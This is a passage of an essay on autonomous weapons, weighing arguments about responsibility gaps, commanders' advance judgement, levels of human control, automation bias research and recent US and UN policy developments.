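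Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. He thinks that children have enough autonomy to make it doubtful whether we can blame the adults who send them into battle, but not enough for us to blame the children. Children can make and carry out their own plans, so the adults do not fully control them, yet children do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment for it. His argument does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person. He expects sophisticated weapons to have this same intermediate degree of autonomy for the foreseeable future.

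Simpson and Müller accept that for some killings nobody is fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller think killings by child soldiers are different. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children, terrorised them, armed them and led them out to kill. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the deaths that followed. Their responsibility does not depend on how evil Kony's aims were. For example, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets her drive off alone is negligent, and is responsible if she crashes.

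They are surely right that Kony is no less responsible because children fired the guns. But the example works because it was wrong to arm the children. Suppose instead that a careful pupil who has had thirty driving lessons suddenly swerves into a cyclist before her instructor can reach the brake. It is much less clear that the instructor is to blame. A commander who sends out a badly tested weapon is like someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. A commander whose weapon has responded correctly to thousands of staged surrenders is more like the instructor, and may be blameless if it malfunctions.

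The Gradient objects that we would not reason this way about soldiers. If a member of an unusually well-trained battalion committed a war crime, nobody would excuse him on the ground that better training had made such crimes rarer. This is true because the soldier is a moral agent whom we can blame directly, but the comparison does not help us find someone to blame when a machine does the killing.

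### Sharing responsibility and accepting it

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that people always share responsibility in war. Soldiers fight for a political community, not purely for their own ends. That community bears some responsibility for how they fight, and their commanders must make sure the people they send are fit to kill. He mentions General Curtis LeMay, who had whole Japanese cities burned in the Second World War. If anyone should have stood trial for this, it was LeMay rather than the men who released the bombs.

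Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and several others raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army, short of recruits, had let him enlist despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green's guilt does not reduce the blame his superiors deserve for leaving him in the field. Schieman thinks that commanders are likewise responsible for recognising what a machine cannot do before they send it to kill.

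This covers weapons that have given some warning, as Green did. It does not cover Sparrow's bomber if the aircraft behaved perfectly in every test. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. But an army cannot make something an officer's fault by treating it as her fault, though it may have good reasons to make her resign or pay. The political community's share of responsibility is easier to establish, since taxpayers bought the weapon and ministers approved it. However, each citizen's share is tiny, and no particular citizen has to explain anything to the dead soldiers' families.

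Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A defence minister, for example, might accept it before a war. She could hardly complain afterwards that it was unfair to hold her responsible, because she volunteered. The proposal also seems to fit Sparrow's own account of respect, which is satisfied if someone accepts responsibility for the decision to take an enemy's life.

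However, a person can take on only some kinds of responsibility in this way. A mother can pay her son's debts but cannot serve his prison sentence, and no court would convict a minister of murder just because she had agreed in advance to accept the guilt. She can promise to explain, apologise, resign and see that the victims receive compensation. That may be much of what the families want, and a minister whose career depended on every munition might question each one more closely before approving it.

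Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust deaths a weapon causes if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share this responsibility. Sparrow excuses the commander because the machine chooses its own targets. On Miller's view, this does not excuse her if she knew that its choices would be unpredictable, because launching it was reckless.

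Miller seems right about any weapon that is seriously unpredictable, but being reckless is not the same wrong as murdering prisoners. Suppose two officers each launch an untested weapon of the same type. One weapon bombs a surrendering column, and the other happens not to meet one. The officers took the same risk, so it is hard to argue that the first is a war criminal and the second merely careless. If testing had shown the risk to be one in a million, and there was a good reason to attack, neither would have been reckless. There may still be a responsibility gap, but it is much smaller than the one Sparrow describes, because it contains only rare killings that careful people had no good reason to expect.

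### Blame, crime and state responsibility

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Moral blame, criminal liability and state responsibility follow different rules, so a gap in one does not necessarily mean a gap in the others.

Criminal liability is usually narrower than moral blame. Under the First Additional Protocol, attacking people who are hors de combat is a grave breach only if it is wilful, which lawyers often take to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. Superiors can also be liable for what their subordinates do. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman stresses that the resulting standard depends on what a commander should have known, not only what he knew. The protocol contains a similar rule for superiors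 who had information that should have alerted them to a subordinate's breach and did not take all feasible measures to prevent it.

Schieman thinks that these principles can accommodate autonomous weapons with little change. But the rule about subordinates applies only when a subordinate has broken the law, which a machine cannot do. Prosecutors would probably have to treat the launch as the commander's own act and prove that she intended the killing or was reckless about it. So there could be a legal gap even where there is no moral one. Miller also distinguishes legal gaps from moral ones.

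Legislators could close the legal gap by making someone strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. Simpson and Müller point out that a strictly liable person need not be blameworthy, but that such a law might do a lot to prevent unjust deaths by giving people an incentive to be careful. Strict liability is easiest to justify when the penalty is financial and a company or ministry pays it. Imprisoning a careful officer to make others more careful would be unfair in the way Sparrow fears.

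A state can be responsible for a wrongful killing even when no individual is guilty. The First Additional Protocol makes each side in a war responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Members of the armed forces launch the weapons, so a state cannot easily escape responsibility by blaming the software. However, it might argue that a malfunction that was nobody's fault is not a violation, and victims often have no court in which they can sue a foreign state. States sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to compensate the families of the Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner.

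### Redress and fewer deaths

The surrendering soldiers had a right not to be attacked, and an army sent the weapon that attacked them. Their families therefore seem to have a claim to redress, whoever turns out to be at fault. Even if nobody is to blame, the killing differs from a death by lightning, which gives the victim no complaint against anyone.

Redress does not always require a culprit. If a murderer dies before his trial, his victim's children may still have a claim to compensation. People can owe compensation because they caused a harm, because they benefited from the activity that led to it, or because they belong to the group on whose behalf it was done. A country benefits when autonomous weapons keep its soldiers safe, so it seems fair that it should pay for the weapons' mistakes. But compensation from the state cannot replace an admission of guilt by the person who did wrong.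 Other things being equal, it is better if wrongdoers make amends themselves.

Other things may not be equal, though. Suppose that soldiers in a certain war would wrongfully kill 100 people, and that someone would be to blame for each death. If the army sends autonomous weapons instead, they will wrongfully kill 40, and nobody will be to blame. Sending soldiers anyway would mean accepting 60 more wrongful deaths in order to have someone to blame, which seems hard to justify to those 60 people. We hold people responsible for violating rights because the rights matter, so it would be strange to prefer more wrongful deaths in order to have better redress for them. The example also overstates how accountable human armies are. Madock, who considers a responsibility gap a minor drawback compared with saving many lives, notes that people seldom have to account for their mistakes and crimes in war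 as it is.

The Gradient essay discusses a different argument against the first step, by the philosopher Stephen Kershnar. He argues that someone about to die of natural causes may still use violence to defend others, although nobody will be able to hold her to account if she makes a mistake. The essay replies that she could still *deserve* blame after her death, whereas Sparrow's worry is that nobody deserves it. The reply is fair, but it makes the first step harder to defend on practical grounds, because blame that nobody can act on does not deter anyone or help the victims' families.

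The responsibility gap is still a reason against using autonomous weapons. If two weapons would wrongfully kill equally many people, an army should choose the one that leaves somebody to answer for the deaths. The number of deaths may also depend on whether anyone expects to answer for them. An officer who wanted prisoners killed could send a machine and blame a malfunction. Sparrow's practical argument, that war crimes would multiply if courts could not prosecute them, is therefore a reason to doubt the estimate of 40 wrongful deaths, but not a reason to prefer 100 deaths to 40.

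Sparrow could appeal to respect and argue that having someone responsible is a condition of fighting justly, not a benefit to weigh against others. But the reply to the argument from dignity applies here too. Soldiers who may want to surrender have an interest in facing whichever enemy is more likely to spare them, even if nobody would stand trial for its mistakes. They could still insist that the army find out what went wrong and tell their families, which requires records and an honest investigation even if nobody is to blame.

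## The commander's judgement and control

The officer who launches the farmland munition is the last person to exercise judgement about the people it attacks. If the munition cannot judge a situation for itself, perhaps she can do so beforehand, when she decides where to send it and what it may attack. Soldiers already rely on advance judgement when they fire long-range missiles. Advance judgement matters more with the munition, because she has to judge every attack it might make.

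### Before the launch

She needs at least rough answers to six questions.

1. *What may the weapon attack?* "Armoured vehicles" is too broad. Some armies carry their wounded in armoured ambulances built on the same hull as a troop carrier, and a target profile based on hull shape could cover both. She has to find out whether the enemy has any here.
2. *Where may it search?* The fields are empty, but a road along their edge might fill with refugees, so she should set the boundary well short of it.
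3. *For how long?* Thirty minutes is reasonable if the enemy armour will take that long to cross. If it will take ten, the other twenty add risk and hardly any benefit.
4. *Which civilians might turn up?* An empty field at noon may not be empty in the evening, when a farmer comes to fetch his tractor.
5. *What have tests shown about the weapon?* She must know that it cannot recognise surrender. She should also know whether the testers tried it in snow, or on vehicles that had stopped.
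6. *When should it stop?* If the enemy surrenders by radio after ten minutes, she needs a way to call the munition back. If jamming might prevent this, she should plan a shorter flight.

Good answers would prevent many wrongful attacks, but probably not the attack on the crew of the man with the pale cloth. The officer can foresee that some crew may surrender in the next half hour. She can estimate how likely this is and decide that stopping the enemy armour is worth the risk. But she cannot make the munition recognise the surrender when it happens. A more imaginative officer with the same munition could avoid this problem only by restricting the munition further or not launching it.

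Her answers also go out of date. Suppose that each minute there is an independent 1% chance of something happening that would have changed her mind. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, within five minutes, 26% within thirty minutes, and 97% within six hours.

### Testing in place of training

Geoffrey Corn (2016), a law professor and former US Army officer, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that armies already use autonomous weapons, because every soldier is one. A soldier reasons for herself in battle, and nobody can guarantee that she will obey the law. An army may still send her, because training and good leadership make it likely that she will obey it. Corn thinks that design and testing must make it similarly likely that a machine will operate within the law.

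A commander continues a soldier's training after she joins the unit by drilling her, correcting her and showing her by example what the unit will not tolerate. He has no such influence over an autonomous weapon. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier who arrives at the front straight from basic training, but adds that even this soldier would soon pick up the unit's attitudes. The commander has to take the weapon's abilities largely on faith, so the people who develop and buy it have most of the influence over whether it complies with the law.

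Corn therefore wants three safeguards in place before an army fields such a weapon. The army must state the weapon's task and purpose precisely, for example to find and suppress enemy air defences, so that lawyers know which use to assess and commanders know which uses to avoid. The state must set standards of legal compliance and reject any weapon that fails them. Finally, the lawyers who review the weapon must understand its software.

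He would set a higher standard for the machine than for a soldier, for two reasons. First, specialists can find the faults in a program, whereas human flaws can stay hidden until it is too late, as with Robert Bales, the American sergeant who murdered sixteen Afghan villagers in 2012. This reason is less convincing now that engineers train networks whose workings they cannot fully understand. Second, a commander in the field can do very little to correct the machine, however its software works.

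But testing a weapon is quite different from training a soldier. As Corn himself says, no training can cover everything that happens in combat, so it aims to develop a soldier's judgement. Testing only gives evidence about how a weapon behaves in certain conditions, and somebody still has to decide whether the current conditions are similar enough.

Corn compares landmines with the Phalanx ship defence, neither of which can tell a soldier from a civilian. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx, because people use it where it is very unlikely to hit civilians. Corn expects field commanders to have less influence as machines learn to reason, and he may be right about such machines. But the farmland munition does not reason, so the officer's choice of where and when to use it matters as much as its tests do.

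### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks how an officer could make such choices responsibly when a weapon acts too fast for her to follow, or so slowly that her attention wanders. Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive in which a patient states which treatments she would want or refuse if she became unable to decide. The officer would state what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

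The officer would first work through possible missions with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones. The directive would then describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out and the officer's attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for each function and what records the system must keep. Her signature alone would not make the directive valid, just as a patient's signature does not prove informed consent. If someone withheld bad test results to get her to sign, the decision would not really be hers.

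Devitt does not endorse any particular weapon, and she acknowledges the weakness of her model. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She thinks armies should take this seriously, but adds that engineers can limit what a machine does, and that it will not revise or depart from what the officer authorised.

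This is only partly reassuring. When an illness takes a course the patient did not foresee, it helps to have a daughter or a doctor who can ask what the patient would have wanted. A munition that follows its directive exactly will do so even when the officer would have wanted something else.

The officer also lacks the patient's authority. Doctors should usually respect a patient's refusal of treatment, even if her reason is silly, because it is her body. The officer has no comparable authority over the crews in the field, so her directive has to be reasonable as well as sincere and well informed. Devitt considers a related objection, that the officer is not putting herself at risk, and replies that she might suffer lasting psychological harm if the weapon did something terrible. That is true, but the crew would have much more to lose.

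A directive would still be useful. The officer would have to answer the six questions before the launch rather than after an inquiry has begun, and investigators could compare what she authorised with what happened.

### Extending a person's will

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) disputes campaigners' frequent objection that nobody controls an autonomous weapon after it is deployed. He uses the example of a thermostat. If he sets it to 72°F in the morning and it turns on the heating in the afternoon, it does what he wanted, although he is not supervising it. Similarly, if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do this, each strike carries out what she wanted.

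Wood calls such a weapon *will-extending*. The user must know it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and must be able to narrow the possibilities by limiting its targets, area and time. If an anti-tank weapon mistakes farm machinery for tanks, the user can keep it away from farms or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. He adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He holds that people need to be in only the policy loop.

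Wood contrasts this with *will-offloading* systems, which lead people to hand their decisions over to a machine. His main example is software that recommends targets. A person makes the final choice, but if she trusts the software more than her own judgement, she may just approve whatever it suggests. He thinks such software can be morally more dangerous than an autonomous weapon, whose user at least has to think the attack through beforehand.

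Wood seems right that control does not require constant supervision, but control in his sense is not very demanding. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. He also imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, while a visiting colleague has a condition that makes cold dangerous. He says that the thermostat was under control and that he neglected his duty to the colleague. By the same reasoning, the officer still controls the munition as it dives on the surrendering crew. So Wood answers the objection that nobody is in control, but does not show that anyone has supplied the missing judgement. He says that his argument is not necessarily a case for using these weapons.

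The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Wood criticises, define control more strictly: a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Wood objects that the law has never required this of any weapon, and a grenade could not do it. This is a good objection to their definition, but the munition's failure to respond to a surrender is still morally important, whether or not we call it a loss of control.

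It is also unclear whether the munition extends the officer's will when it attacks this crew, because her reason for launching it may not apply to men who have given up. A corporal with the same order would understand this, but the munition carries out her instruction even when doing so no longer serves her purpose.

Whether a system extends or replaces someone's will depends on how people use it. An officer who launches the munition into a certain field only because targeting software recommended it has left the decision to the software before launch.

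### A human decision for each attack

The obvious alternative is to have somebody watching when the munition detects the vehicle. An operator who saw the pale cloth could wait, as the sergeant would. In 2013 Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Human Rights Watch also wants people to control each attack, not just the overall operation.

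Wood replies that this is a disguised ban, and that it would also forbid missile defences that have to react faster than people can. The ban is not well disguised, since Human Rights Watch openly campaigns for one, but his point about missile defences is strong. He adds that an "attack" in law can be a large operation made up of many strikes. Campaigners could respond by asking for control over each strike.

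A graded requirement might avoid the problem. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for a single formula. They think that control at the planning stage, which the Dutch government accepts, is too little, and that requiring the same strict control over every weapon is too much. In their view, human control has to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that someone is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. They instead adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

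| Level | What the human does | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | For targets that people identified in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Supervises, and can abort an attack | For defending occupied sites and vehicles |
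| 5 | Sets the mission's goals before launch and does nothing more | Never |

States would have to agree on the exceptions at levels 3 and 4. Anything that makes a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or flying in a swarm, would be a reason for more human control.

The farmland munition is at level 5, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it. Even in empty fields, they would want a person to approve each attack, partly to check whether anyone is hors de combat. Because the munition loiters, they might want level 1 or 2. This seems the right result for the crew who may be surrendering.

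However, a complete ban on level 5 goes too far. Suppose an unattended gun on an uninhabited rock shoots down unmanned drones over open sea. Nobody is in danger, and the enemy can lose only property. Amoroso and Tamburrini want moral agents to decide about property too, but we let sprinklers ruin carpets without consulting anyone. Level 4 can also involve less human control than it seems to. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit in a footnote that with some defences, the supervisor may not be able to react in time. When that happens, almost all of the useful judgement comes from the people who set up the system and decided when to turn it on.

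### People who defer to machines

Human approval adds little if people approve whatever the machine proposes. For decades, psychologists have studied *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated advice too much.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. Those with the aid also tended to follow its advice when it was wrong, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

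*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the military case. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of them again without its mark, said whether it was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

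Neither experiment tested trained soldiers. Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked picture again, so they had reason to take a second opinion seriously. The students in the flight task deferred even though they had the evidence in front of them. Their deference is more worrying because an operator looking at a live picture of the man on the hull would also have the evidence in view.

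How much people rely on AI also seems to depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, which levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore reduce over-reliance, though a one-day course could conceivably increase it.

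Trained crews make such mistakes too. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. In one case the system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

This evidence does not show that armies should remove the operator. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An attentive operator who rejects 80% of the wrong ones lets 10 wrongful attacks through. An operator who mostly defers to the software and rejects only 10% of them lets 45 through, slightly fewer than the 50 that would occur with no operator. But an army that trusts its operators to catch errors may use the software where targets are harder to identify. If 100 of its proposals are then wrong, the deferential operator lets 90 through, and civilians would have been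 safer with no operator and a more cautious commander.

Time pressure makes careful approval harder. Some operators of Project Maven have less than a minute for each target, and a 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a window for authorising attacks that is "measured in seconds". The farmland munition could usually allow more time, because it can keep circling while someone studies the picture. Human approval is therefore most practical, and likely to be more careful, for slow weapons whose targets are not about to kill anyone.

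The officer can decide before launch when the munition needs human approval to attack. She might let it attack moving vehicles without approval but require approval for any vehicle that has stopped, and program it to hold fire if it loses contact. The enemy could then protect his stationary vehicles by jamming the link. Whether she can accept that depends on what those vehicles might do later. Crews who surrendered while their vehicles were moving would still be at risk.

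### What governments require

American policy leaves a lot to the commander. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require anyone to approve each attack. The 2012 version used almost the same words, which refer to the judgement of people, though Corn read that version as requiring the weapon itself to exercise human-like judgement.

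The directive also requires realistic testing. According to a Department of Defense summary, anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not apply to mines. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study on aircraft identification and was a Pentagon official when the department issued the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Some weapons need approval from senior officials, but Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need".

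These rules may change. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). That period has ended, but no revised text appears to be public. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but the bill does not explain what that judgement would involve (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon has also set deadlines for work on a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

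Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

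The experts' 2025 draft at the UN talks in Geneva refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that this phrase replaced "meaningful human control" because some states thought the older one had become too political. The draft also says that a weapon's effects should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it, and that a responsible chain of command should operate it. Amoroso and Tamburrini could probably accept this wording along with Wood and still disagree with him about the farmland munition, because it does not say which contexts require a person to approve each attack.

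In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, held a Review Conference in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

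The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Even if the experts finish on time, their text will become binding only if the parties agree to adopt it as a protocol, and then only for the states that accept it.
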